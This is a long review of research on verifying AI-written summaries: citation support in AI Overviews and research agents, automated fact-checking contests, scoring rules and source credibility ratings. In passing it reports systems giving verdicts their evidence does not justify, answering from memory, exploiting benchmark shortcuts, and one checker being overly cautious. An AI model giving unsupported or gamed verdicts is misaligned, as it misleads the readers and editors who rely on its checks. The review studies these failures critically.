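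The verifier, again Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, may also have been too lenient. Two people checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and agreed with 98. Both mistakes were too lenient, one among the 20 "clear" verdicts and one among the 20 "vague" ones. Forty verdicts are too few to measure leniency well, and even a little would matter because the verifier passed so many claims. If 5% of the claims it passed were unsupported, the overall share of unsupported claims would be about 15% instead of 11%. In the YouTube study's two hand-labeled samples, Grok 4.1 Fast missed 21 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged only nine supported ones.

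The "vague" label could also be a little lenient. The paper's example is a claim that the 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m., but the source gave that time for the 2025 ceremony.

Onweller and colleagues had models write long reports and found much less support for the claims in them. Among the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the share of supported claims ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. The three open-source models scored between 24% and 51%, and most of their attempts failed to produce a report with usable citations.

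Support fell by an average of 42 percentage points in the two models tested as the limit on tool calls, such as searches, rose from 2 to 150. Much of GPT-5.4's drop came early, with support already down to 46% at a limit of 10 calls. Claude Opus 4.6 fell less, from 80% to 58% over the whole range. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much information to keep track of.

Evidence from inside such systems fits that explanation. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source research systems, in which several AI agents search, take notes and write, using each other's output. The components that summarized one page at a time made mistakes in about 1% to 15% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, a component that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of sentences.

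Hirsch and colleagues also traced the errors in AI-Q's finished reports and found that about 85% came from the agent that assembles the report. Roughly 31% of that agent's errors were statements its material didn't support, and the rest were problems with citations, such as a missing link or reliance on notes that had no source. When a claim fails a support check, then, the model may have made it up, or it may have lost the link to real evidence. These percentages are approximate, because the automatic labels matched human ones on only 76% of sentences.

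### Why the rates are so far apart

The three studies found support rates of 89%, 39% to 77%, and 57%. They tested different systems on different questions, and they also used different rules for what counts as support.

| | Xu and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | AI Overviews on trending queries | Long research reports | AI Overviews on health questions |
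| What they tested | Atomic claims | Sentences | Paragraphs and bullet points |
| Compared with | All pages the overview cites | One cited page at a time | Pages cited for that statement |
| Borderline cases | Vague support passes | Uncertain support fails | Passes if at least half its sentences do |
| Support rate | 89% | 39% to 77% for frontier models | 47%, or 57% after correction |

Pooling the pages probably accounts for a good part of the gap. Overviews in the first study cited about eight pages on average, and a claim passed if any of them supported it. If someone swapped the first two links in the Eastmere summary, the burglary claim would still pass a pooled check, although a reader who clicked its link would find only quotes from residents. A pooled check measures whether the summary as a whole reflects its sources, but each link has to be tested to find out whether readers can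 find the evidence where the summary sends them.

Checking each page separately can be too strict. If a sentence has two links and each page supports half of it, both citations may fail because neither page supports the whole sentence. Applying a link to all the earlier sentences in a passage adds failures when the writer meant it to cover only the last sentence. Counting uncertain cases as failures lowers the pass rate further.

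The result also depends on how much of the page the verifier reads. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters, perhaps 800 words, when they tested whether a page was on topic. They mention no such limit for the support test, but if they used the same one, a claim based on the end of a long article would have failed. Agnoli and colleagues split each page into overlapping sections instead of cutting it. But HallOumi had to find the support within a single section, so a claim that combined facts from the top and bottom of a long page could still fail.

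Paywalled and blocked pages have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues checked claims against whatever text they had, so a claim could count as unsupported if the evidence for it was behind a paywall. Agnoli and colleagues excluded a statement from their calculation if no readable page supported it and at least one cited page was unreadable, which removed 11% of all statements.

They also left out factual statements with no link, which made up another 21%. Leaving them out is reasonable when measuring link quality, but they belong in the total when measuring how much of an overview a reader can check. Counting them as unsupported would lower HallOumi's uncorrected rate from 47% to about 33%.

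Subject matter explains less of the difference between studies than one might expect. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the trending queries were much simpler than their health questions, and many surely were. But within the health study, support fell only from 52% on the simplest questions to 46% on the most complex. Health was also the best category in the study by Xu and colleagues, with support for 95% of claims, although that figure comes from only 74 overviews. The same verifier can also give different results on the same product. Agnoli and colleagues note that Oumi, the company behind HallOumi, found support for 67% of AI Overview statements in its own test, along with many correct answers that lacked proper support.

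Some published figures look worse because they count whole answers rather than individual claims. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues in which 50% to 90% of the medical answers from seven models lacked full support. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked it. In the AI Overviews study, 11% of claims were unsupported, but 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

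### Support and accuracy in the health study

To measure accuracy, Agnoli and colleagues had GPT-4.1 apply the physicians' criteria for each question. The overviews earned 54% of the points available for accuracy and lost most of the rest by omitting information. For some questions, the physicians had named specific wrong or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22% of the overviews for those questions made at least one of them.

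The correlation between support and accuracy was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without links earned 40% of the points on a combined score for accuracy and completeness, and those with links earned 39%.

One explanation is that Google's model writes much of the answer from its training and the links come afterward. Research by van Dort and Heuss, which *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* also describes, makes this plausible. They looked inside a retrieval-augmented model and found that whether it attached a citation was separable from whether the cited passage was the source of the statement. But the health study can't show that this happened at Google, and the cited pages may themselves have been outdated or wrong.

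The measurements were also rough. HallOumi disagreed with people on 19 of the 100 statements they checked, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians only about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Such errors could hide a weak relationship between support and accuracy, but a strong one should still have been visible.

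## Checking a claim against independent evidence

A citation check can establish only that one page supports a claim. To find out whether the claim is true, a program has to look for evidence elsewhere, a process researchers call automated fact-checking. For the bridge whose opening year a newspaper misprinted as 1974, the program would search for other accounts of the opening. It should reject 1974 if a dated photograph of the ceremony and the engineers' report show a different year, and it should give no extra weight to five websites that copied the date from the newspaper.

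This is much harder than a citation check, because the program must find the evidence itself and sometimes there is none to find.

### The stages of a fact-check

The program starts by choosing which claims to check. A long summary may contain dozens, and searching for evidence on all of them takes time and money. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *VEX-Bench* that having an AI agent check a made-up news article cost 3 to 169 times as much as having a model write one. A claim is worth checking if it is specific enough to be right or wrong and an error would matter. In the Eastmere summary, the claim that the council refused to reopen the police station is a good candidate because council records should settle it and a resident might act on it.

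Next, the program writes search questions, because searching for the claim itself works poorly. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports a small test on 20 claims. Searching for the claim's own words found complete evidence for 6 of them. Questions that a language model wrote raised this to 9, and questions that people wrote raised it to 16. A much larger set of queries reached 19, but some of those queries drew on answers that people had already found, which a real checker wouldn't have. For Eastmere, a useful question would be "When did the council last vote on the police station?"

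The next step is to retrieve evidence. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025) describes a simple system that searches a store of web pages. It cuts the pages into passages of up to 2,048 characters and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then finds the 40 passages closest in meaning to the claim, narrows them to 10 that differ from one another, and adds the text before and after each. The result is about 60,000 characters, or 33 pages, of possible evidence. Some evidence is lost before this stage because the software can't read the page. In the store for the 2025 contest, which this system won, each claim had about 1,019 web addresses, but the organizers got usable text from only 593.

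A language model then uses the evidence to reach a verdict. In Ullrich and Drchal's system, the model writes up to ten questions about the claim, answers each from a numbered source, and rates four possible verdicts from 1 to 5. The system selects the verdict with the highest rating. The model writes the questions after the evidence has been retrieved, so they help organize the evidence instead of guiding the search.

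Finally, the program gives a justification, which lets a person see how the evidence led to the verdict, but the justification needs checking too. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, Schlichtkrull, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined 20 cases from each of four leading systems, all of which an automatic test had failed to confirm. One system copied its answers from its sources. For the other three, the sources supported the answers in 19, 17 and 12 of the 20 cases. The mistakes typically came from taking a snippet out of context.

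A model can be better at some stages of fact-checking than others. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FactArena, a framework in which AI judges compare two models' work at each stage. Among 16 models, mostly from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest verdict accuracy, 66.5%, but ranked fourth overall. OpenAI's o3 ranked first with 65.0%, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked second with only 55.1%, because the judges preferred its handling of the evidence and its explanations. The judges' joint votes matched those of human experts in 75 of 100 comparisons, so small differences in rank mean little. The accuracy figures are low partly because each model saw only the title and snippet of the top Google result.

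### From Wikipedia claims to real ones

Most of this research follows a pattern set in 2018 by FEVER (Fact Extraction and VERification). This dataset has 185,445 claims that people wrote for it, and Wikipedia is the only source of evidence. A system has to find the relevant sentences and label each claim supported, refuted or "not enough information". *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) discusses one of these claims, that Queen is a British rock band formed in London.

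Claims written from Wikipedia are easier to check than most real claims, because the evidence usually exists and tends to use similar words. The system also has only one source to search, and that source is fairly consistent. A politician's claim may leave out the year or country it refers to, and the evidence may be spread over several websites that disagree with each other and use quite different wording from the claim.

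AVeriTeC, which Schlichtkrull and two colleagues introduced in 2023, uses claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. In one, from November 2020, the US politician Morgan Griffith said that the country had succeeded in reducing greenhouse gas emissions in previous years. Those emissions fell from 7,371 million metric tons in 2007 to 6,472 million in 2017, but carbon dioxide emissions rose by an estimated 3.4% in 2018. The dataset's verdict is "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". A system that stopped after finding the first two figures would not reach that verdict.

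The reference evidence for each claim consists of questions and answers with web sources. All of it had to be online before the claim was made, so that a system can't copy the verdict from a later fact-check.

### The AVeriTeC score

A correct verdict may be a lucky guess. In AVeriTeC's 2025 test set, 72% of the claims were refuted, so a program that answered "refuted" every time would get 72% of the verdicts right without reading anything. The AVeriTeC score therefore counts a correct verdict only if the system also found good enough evidence:

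**AVeriTeC score = claims with a correct verdict and adequate evidence / all claims**

If a system gets 70 of 100 verdicts right but has adequate evidence for only 40 of those 70, its score is 40%.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as adequate. In 2024, the organizers used METEOR, a measure of how closely two texts match in wording. They paired each reference question and answer with the closest one from the system and averaged the scores. They counted an average of 0.25 or more as adequate.

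Schlichtkrull and colleagues found that this scoring method gave high scores to some evidence that contradicted the reference, with different numbers, because the wording was similar. Submitting the same question several times could also raise a score slightly. Good evidence could fail if it answered the question in a different way. For example, to compare South Africa's alcohol consumption with that of other African countries, one system might find the country's rank and another the liters per person. Both are useful, but they share few words.

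The 2025 contest replaced METEOR with Ev2R, in which a language model splits the reference evidence into atomic facts and counts how many the system's evidence supports. To pass, the system's evidence must support more than half of the facts, which means at least three if the reference contains four.

Akhtar and colleagues measured a correlation of about 0.4 between Ev2R scores and people's ratings of how much of the reference evidence a system had found. That is better than METEOR, whose scores had almost no correlation with those ratings, but it is still modest. Ev2R can easily pass an individual system's evidence when a person would fail it, or the reverse.

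### Why 63%, 33% and 55% are not a trend

The winning scores in the last three annual contests were 63%, 33.17% and 0.5455 (about 55%). The contests differed too much for these scores to show that performance fell and then partly recovered.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | Text | Text | Text with images |
| Size of test set | About 2,200 | 1,000 | 352 |
| Models | Any | Open-weight only | Any |
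| Time and hardware | No such limit | One minute per claim on one graphics processor | No such limit |
| Own web search | Allowed | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Evidence test | Similar wording, at least 0.25 | Share of reference facts, above 0.5 | Share of reference evidence, at least 0.3 |
| Winning score | 63% | 33.17% | 54.55% |

The 2024 winner used GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading general model. Its score may be somewhat too high, because the evidence store for some claims accidentally included the fact-checkers' own articles about those claims.

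In 2025, the organizers wanted systems that a small newsroom could afford and other researchers could reproduce. They allowed only open-weight models, which anyone can download, and ran every system on the same modest machine. The winning system used Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters, a small model for the time.

Switching to the new evidence test was enough to change how systems ranked. Ullrich and Drchal list the scores of seven 2025 systems under both the old and new tests, using the same answers to the same claims. Their own winning system scored 41% on the old test and 33% on the new one. The organizers' baseline, a simple system for others to beat, had the highest score on the old test, 50%, but tied for the lowest on the new one, 20%.

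The 2026 contest, AVerImaTeC, changed the task to checking claims that pair text with one or more pictures, such as a real photograph with a false caption (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026, *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task*). A system may have to find out where a picture first appeared as well as check the text. The winning system used Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its evidence was all text. The automatic evidence scores again correlated only loosely with people's ratings, at about 0.3, compared with 0.5 between two people's ratings.

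Using a strong commercial model did not guarantee a high score. The third-placed team's system called GPT-5.1 once per claim. Each call cost about $0.013, according to the abstract in *Proceedings of the Ninth Fact Extraction and VERification Workshop (FEVER)* (2026). That is cheap enough for routine use, but the system scored only 35%.

### Nine systems on four datasets

Running the same systems on several datasets gives a fairer comparison. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, August 2026) tested nine methods on four datasets. The methods ranged from random guessing to two systems from the 2025 contest. AVeriTeC has claims from the open web, SciFact has biomedical claims written by experts, ClimateCheck has social media posts about the climate, and ClimateFEVER has climate claims to check against Wikipedia.

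The scores below are macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each verdict, and macro-F1 averages these numbers, so a rare verdict counts as much as a common one. A perfect score is 1.

| Method | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Word statistics, claim only | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
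| Longformer, claim only | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with evidence | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| AIC CTU | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| SANCTUARY | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

AIC CTU is the 2025 winner. Usmanova and colleagues call SANCTUARY the runner-up, although the organizers' results list its team third. SANCTUARY scored 0.70 on SciFact, by far the best of any system, but only 0.31 on the climate posts, slightly below random guessing, so a publisher could not have predicted the second result from the first.

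The climate posts are hard to check mainly because they use different language from the evidence. One post reads roughly "LOL the ice caps are disappearing fast", with a hashtag, while the evidence store contains 394,269 abstracts of scientific papers, few of which use such language. For this post, retrieval found an unrelated abstract about sea-surface temperature. Claims in ClimateCheck shared about half as much vocabulary with their correct evidence as claims in SciFact or AVeriTeC did.

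Poor evidence can make a model less accurate than no evidence would. Llama 3.1 70B was 19 percentage points less accurate when given retrieved abstracts with the climate posts than when given the posts alone. But on AVeriTeC, retrieved evidence raised its accuracy by 7 points.

To measure how much retrieval limited the models' accuracy, the team replaced the retrieved evidence with evidence chosen by human annotators. Accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points across the four datasets. The gains were largest on ClimateFEVER, where a verdict often depends on combining several Wikipedia passages. The test covered only two models, the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but both improved on all four datasets.

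### Guessing the verdict from the claim

Apart from random guessing, two methods in the table use no evidence. The word-statistics method counts the words in a claim and gives more weight to unusual ones. It learns from thousands of labeled examples which words tend to go with which verdict. Longformer, a small language model, learns from the same examples. Both did far better on the climate posts than the systems that searched for evidence.

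Methods based on word statistics can't determine whether a new claim is true. They have learned what false claims in the dataset tend to sound like, perhaps because certain phrases are popular among people who deny climate change. They would probably reject a true claim written in that style and accept a false one written in a sober style. The word-statistics method beat random guessing by 27 points on ClimateCheck and 14 points on AVeriTeC, but by only 6.5 points on SciFact, which makes SciFact a better test than the other two of whether a system uses evidence.

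Lin and colleagues tested for a related weakness by reversing the meaning of claims. Of their 400 claims, 85 were so easy that all 16 models judged them correctly. When the team reversed those 85, average accuracy dropped from 100% to 68%. Some drop was inevitable because the team had selected claims with a perfect record, but a model with reliable knowledge of the facts should have judged most of the reversed versions correctly too.

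The reference labels also contain mistakes. Usmanova and colleagues had two Claude models review 40 apparent errors, and both models classified 38% of these as labeling mistakes or debatable cases. The two models agreed only moderately, and AI reviewers may share the blind spots of the systems they review. Even so, the team's advice not to read much into differences of less than 5 points is sensible.

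### Newer models and live search

Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, and current models are far stronger. Usmanova and colleagues ran a smaller test with Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, on 63 AVeriTeC claims. It got 81% right when given only the claim, 38% with retrieved evidence and 87% with the correct evidence. Allowing a second search when its answer was uncertain raised accuracy with retrieved evidence from 38% to 48%.

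These results should be interpreted cautiously because the evidence was retrieved by basic word matching in a fixed store, which is much cruder than a modern search engine. If the passages were irrelevant, "not enough evidence" would have been a sensible answer, but the benchmark would have marked it wrong. The gap between 81% and 87% is only four claims. Opus 4.8's training data may also have included the published fact-checks of these claims, which would help it on old claims but not on this week's.

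Tests of commercial chatbots on recent news give a better idea of how they perform in ordinary use. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) covers 12,600 answers to factual questions about emerging news over 14 days. The chatbots got 88.1% right on average, and the best four exceeded 90%. Gemini 3 Flash made about one error in 22 questions and GPT-5 one in 7. Disputed claims are harder than these questions, which had definite answers and were asked under favorable conditions.

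*NewsBench* (2026) comes closer to fact-checking. AI judges decided whether claims in news answers were true, and their verdicts matched those of experts with a macro-F1 of 0.69. That score is not comparable with SANCTUARY's 0.48 on AVeriTeC, because the judges chose between two verdicts instead of four. With two equally common verdicts, random guessing would score about 0.5.

Web search does not always help a strong model much. In *WildSEEK* (2026), turning on search raised GPT-5.4's factuality score by 0.006 and slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. The models may have been able to answer most of the questions without search, in which case search would matter more for recent events.

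When given the right evidence, the newest models make few mistakes. *SciTrue* (2026) reports an accuracy of 96.2% on pairs of scientific claims for a system that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. But the team found that the order of the claims in the released data revealed the answers and had to correct for this, so even near-perfect scores need to be checked for such shortcuts.

Together, these studies suggest that a current assistant with search can usually be trusted to find a well-documented fact, such as who won an election. They give much less reason to trust its verdict on a claim that informed people dispute.

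### What no search can settle

Some claims have no good evidence online. Early reports of breaking news are often incomplete and copied from one another. Ten articles with the same death toll may all rely on one police statement. A fact-checking program can report what officials had said by a certain time, but it should attach that time to its verdict and check again later.

There is little public evidence for checking a summary's claims about private matters. For example, only the people in a closed meeting may know whether a minister threatened to resign there. Huang and colleagues found that models could generate made-up claims about real institutions that a checking agent could not confirm or refute without experts or unpublished data.

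Anonymous sources cause a similar problem. A program can confirm only that a newspaper quoted "a senior official". It can't contact the official or judge whether they were in a position to know. Finding the quote in three other newspapers doesn't help if they took it from the first.

A forecast becomes true or false only on the date it refers to. If a summary says that Eastmere's burglaries will double next year, a program can check who made the forecast and which figures they used. It can also check the facts behind a value judgment. Whether the council should reopen the police station depends partly on what residents are willing to pay for, but a program can check the cost of running the station.

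Good evidence sometimes conflicts, as when two careful studies reach opposite results because they followed different groups of people. A single verdict would hide the disagreement. Automated systems are bad at recognizing such cases. In 2025, no team scored above 0.06 on claims that AVeriTeC labels "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". Usmanova and colleagues point out that the label is part of the problem, because it covers both sources that disagree and speakers who select only the convenient facts.

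For obscure subjects, there may be too few pages to check against. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) has a language model write encyclopedia articles, moving from well-known subjects to increasingly obscure ones. In a sample of 20,092 claims, the share that outside sources confirmed fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they contradicted stayed below 2%. The rest were unverifiable. These results don't establish the paper's conclusion that the model was not making more false statements about obscure subjects, because the pages that could have refuted the unverifiable claims were missing along with those that could have confirmed them. Somebody could also easily plant the only online "evidence" about an obscure subject.

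### When to give no verdict

Fact-checking systems should abstain on all these claims, but they have been poor at it. In the 2025 contest, no system scored above 0.1 on claims with the reference verdict "not enough evidence". The 2026 winner scored zero on such claims, although the test included only about 21 of them.

Systems also give verdicts that their own evidence doesn't justify. Akhtar and colleagues asked people to read the evidence that the 2025 systems had retrieved and reach their own verdicts. When people thought the evidence was insufficient, the systems gave the same verdict in only 24% of cases and labeled the claim supported or refuted in 70%. The sample was small, but the 2024 results were similar.

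The scoring encourages this. Suppose a checker gains one point for a correct verdict, loses *c* points for a wrong one and gets nothing for abstaining. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected gain from answering is *p* - *c*(1 - *p*), so it should answer only when

**p > c / (1 + c)**

If a wrong verdict does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the checker should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. The AVeriTeC score subtracts nothing for a wrong verdict, so a system can only gain by guessing. One team in 2024 prevented its system from answering "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence", which makes sense in a contest but would be a bad design for a newsroom.

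Deng and colleagues tested whether models abstain when their evidence is removed. They asked a model for a verdict and the sentences that justified it, deleted those sentences, and asked again. A model that relied on the evidence should switch to "not enough information". On FEVER claims, GPT-4o mini kept 45% of its original accuracy after the first deletion and 22% after four rounds. Some of the remaining accuracy may be legitimate, since another sentence in the document may also support the claim, but the model was probably often answering from memory.

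Training largely fixed the problem. A small Llama model trained to abstain on examples with the evidence removed kept less than 1% of its accuracy after the first deletion, as it should. The same model with ordinary training kept 89%. Both versions judged about 96% of the claims correctly when the evidence was present, so an accuracy test would not have distinguished them. The models in this study were small or fairly old, and newer ones may behave differently.

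A checker can also be too cautious. In *LiveFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 judged 1,390 fake claims using evidence that explicitly contradicted them. It identified 83% as fake. It called only three of the others real, but gave no firm verdict on most of them. A checker like this would rarely mislead anyone, but an editor would still have to check the many claims it left open.

### How far fact-checkers agree

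All of these scores treat somebody's verdict as correct, usually that of a professional fact-checker or trained annotator. These people often agree with each other, but how much they agree depends on the claims.

Researchers usually measure agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. In *Multi-Hop Fact Checking of Political Claims* (2020), annotators who read evidence from fact-checking articles reached 0.64 on real political claims, slightly below the 0.68 for claims written for the FEVER dataset. Experts judging recent news claims in *NewsBench* reached only 0.39. One of those claims was that most states openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Two experts could read the same speeches and disagree about whether they represent "most states".

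*Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023), a study of posts on Twitter (now X), reports a much higher figure. When users had replied to a post with several links to professional fact-checks, an average of 97.9% of the links agreed with the majority verdict. But only 6% of the posts with any such link had more than one, and these were probably prominent falsehoods that were easy to judge. Some of the links may also have led to the same article.

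Fact-checkers also use different scales. PolitiFact has six ratings, from "true" to "pants on fire", while Snopes has labels such as "mixture", "miscaptioned" and "scam". Researchers who combine their ratings must decide where each label belongs. *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023) counts a Snopes rating of "mixture" as false. Another team could reasonably leave such claims out, which would change a system's measured accuracy.

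In AVeriTeC, one annotator writes questions and answers about a claim and gives a verdict, and a second gives a verdict after seeing only those questions and answers. If the verdicts differ, another pair of annotators tries, and if they also disagree, AVeriTeC drops the claim. This makes the reference verdicts more reliable, but the dataset then tests systems on fewer of the claims that people find hardest.

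When an AI judge disagrees with an expert, the expert is not always right. In *NewsBench*, a senior fact-checker reviewed more than 200 claims that the AI judge had flagged as false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of cases, the flag was correct or pointed to a real ambiguity. One claim was that all restrictions on Iran's missile program had expired, when some remained.

A further problem is that fact-checkers mostly investigate statements they suspect are false. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 8.0% of 118,112 claims in a collection of professional fact-checks were rated true. By contrast, when users asked Grok, the chatbot on X, about posts they had picked, 51.4% of its true-or-false answers were "true".

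Most claims in AI summaries are probably true, so a checker that does well on professional fact-checks may raise many false alarms on summaries. Suppose it catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 10% of true ones in both settings. If 720 of 1,000 claims are false, as in AVeriTeC, it flags 604, and 95% of those flags are correct. If 50 of 1,000 claims from summaries are false, it flags 135, and only 30% of those flags are correct.

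## Judging whether the sources can be trusted

A program that searches for independent evidence needs a way to rate the reliability of the pages it finds. Credibility scores are the usual shortcut and a reasonable way to avoid sites that publish hoaxes, but they can't show whether five articles that agree are five separate reports or one report and four copies.

### How raters score websites

Media Bias Fact Check (MBFC) publishes a widely used list of news outlet ratings. According to its *Methodology*, human reviewers read at least 10 headlines and 5 full stories from an outlet, then score it from 0 (best) to 10 on each of four faults: failed fact-checks (40% of the total), poor sourcing (25%), lack of transparency about owners and authors (25%) and one-sidedness (10%). An outlet scoring 4, 6, 7 and 6 has a weighted total of 1.60 + 1.50 + 1.75 + 0.60 = 5.45, which MBFC labels "mixed".

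A second calculation sorts outlets into high, medium and low credibility. Factual reporting earns up to 4 points, freedom from political bias up to 3 and web traffic up to 2, and an outlet gets 1 more if it has existed for ten years. It needs 6 points for "high". The *Bangkok Post*, one of MBFC's examples, gets only 1 point for factual reporting but a combined 5 for mild bias, heavy traffic and age. It then loses a point for Thailand's limited press freedom and ends up with 5, which is medium. In a country with a freer press, the same newspaper would be rated high. A new, little-read site with a perfect factual record and a clear political slant would also get 5, so the category partly measures popularity and politics.

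MBFC acknowledges that its ratings are human judgments, tailored mainly to US politics. At NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, journalists score each site out of 100 on nine weighted criteria, according to its *Website Rating Process and Criteria*. At Ad Fontes Media, at least three analysts, with left, right and center views, rate individual articles, and the company combines the results into a rating for the outlet.

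These lists cover different sites and use different scales. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six of them in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and built a combined score for 11,520 websites. Most sites were missing from some lists, so the team trained a model to estimate the missing ratings from the existing ones. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures as much of the variation between sites as possible. This combination, the first principal component or "PC1", is the combined score, and it captured 68% of the variation.

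PC1 scores run from 0 to 1. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Infowars 0.05. These scores can distinguish between outlets that a category list would put in the same tier. The raters mostly agreed on which sites were better, with correlations between pairs of lists ranging from 0.32 to 0.86, but they disagreed sharply about some sites. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from a panel of professional fact-checkers. Its PC1 score is 0.54, so a middling score can mean either a mediocre site or one that experts disagree about. The ratings behind PC1 date from 2022 or earlier, and some sites will have changed since.

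### What a site's score leaves out

A site-level score treats every page on a site as equally good, which Lin and colleagues concede is rarely if ever true. Poorly rated sites often reprint accurate Associated Press stories, and a program that rejected sites by score would reject those stories too. Good sites also publish errors. Science Feedback, a nonprofit that checks claims about science, describes another combined rating in *Consensus Credibility Scores*. The rating draws partly on databases of pages that fact-checkers have flagged. The BBC appears in those databases more than 100 times because it publishes so much and interviews guests who don't have to follow its editorial rules. Science Feedback therefore adjusts the counts for each site's traffic.

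In the Eastmere example, a high score for the newspaper behind the second link would not show how many residents it had interviewed.

Scores are least informative for social platforms. Science Feedback removes these platforms from its data on flagged pages because one score for everything users post would be meaningless. PC1 includes them, giving Facebook 0.41, though Facebook's own news section gets 0.83. A single score for YouTube would cover both a teaching hospital's channel and one run by a seller of miracle cures. This matters because *Who Anchors AI Overviews in Health?* (2026) found that YouTube was the site Google's health overviews cited most often in the US.

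Many sites have no score. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of AI search engines, 59% of the websites cited appeared only once, and raters have probably not scored most sites that obscure. The website of a small town's council or police force will usually be unrated, even when it is the best source available.

### Do AI Overviews cite better sites than ordinary search?

Three studies have compared the sources of Google's AI Overviews with ordinary search results, with different results. Aral, Li and Zuo (2026), in *The Rise of AI Search*, found that the overviews cited more low-credibility sites. Xu and colleagues found that the overviews' sources were more credible on average, with a mean credibility score (PC1) of 0.732, compared with 0.611 for links on the first page of results. Agnoli and colleagues found that the overviews' sources on health questions were worse on four of six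 criteria and no different on the other two.

| | Aral and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Searches and questions from older public datasets | Trending searches | Realistic health questions |
| Date | 2024 and 2025 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Score | MBFC's credibility tiers for sites | PC1 for sites | Six criteria for individual pages |
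| Compared with | First page of results | All links on the first page | Top five results |
| Overview links with a score | 18.7% | 60.4% | All readable pages |
| Overviews' sources | Worse | Better | Slightly worse |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies scored sources. Aral and colleagues combined MBFC's medium and low tiers and called both "low credibility", so replacing a highly rated site with a medium one would have counted as an increase in low-credibility sources. But the choice of MBFC can't be the whole explanation, because the overviews still scored much higher when Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with MBFC's ratings for factual reporting. They found no significant difference when they used a score based on how news sites link to one another.

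Unrated sites are a bigger problem. MBFC had rated only about a fifth of the links that Aral and colleagues collected, so nobody knows whether the rest would strengthen or reverse their result. PC1 covered more, but it still omitted about 40% of the overviews' links and just over half of those on the first page. For example, nfl.com was unrated, though it is an excellent source for the league's schedule. In Xu and colleagues' own checks, the overviews' lead in PC1 depended heavily on which sites were included. With the same score and searches, the lead was 0.133 among links that MBFC had also rated, but 0.008 among links on another of the six lists that Lin and colleagues compared.

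The result also depends on how much of the first page counts as "ordinary search". Xu and colleagues counted every link, about 32 per page, compared with 8 in a typical overview. Half of the first-page links led to platforms such as Facebook, Reddit and YouTube, compared with 14% of the overviews' links. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) counted only the nine or ten standard results and found a much smaller difference, with social platforms supplying 13.4% of ordinary results and 8.5% of overview sources.

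Few people read 32 links. When Xu and colleagues compared only the top result, ordinary search had a better average than the overviews, 0.777 to 0.740. It also led for the top three, 0.753 to 0.736, and the two were almost equal for the top five. The overviews led only when the comparison included results further down the page.

This makes Agnoli and colleagues' health study easier to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' study, because Agnoli and colleagues compared the overviews with the top five results. The subject of health is a less likely explanation for the difference, since the overviews' sources scored higher than the full first page in Xu and colleagues' small health sample (0.737 versus 0.645).

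Agnoli and colleagues also used different criteria, adapted from two standard checklists for health websites. They checked whether a page names a qualified author or institution, gives dates and references, discloses its funding, and says that it doesn't replace a doctor. The overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, while ordinary search returned more pages from hospitals and government health services. The differences were small, at most about a fifth of a standard deviation, and may matter little for accuracy. Overviews whose sources scored higher on one checklist were very slightly less accurate and complete, while those whose sources scored higher on the other were slightly more so.

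The 2026 studies are fairly consistent. Google's overviews seem to cite better sites than the first page of results as a whole, but no better, and perhaps slightly worse, than the few results most people would have read. The finding by Aral and colleagues is harder to reconcile with these studies. Google may have improved its selection since 2025, or their older, more general queries may have led to different kinds of sites. Running both sets of queries on the same day and scoring the sites with the same list would help explain the difference.

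### When several sources are really one

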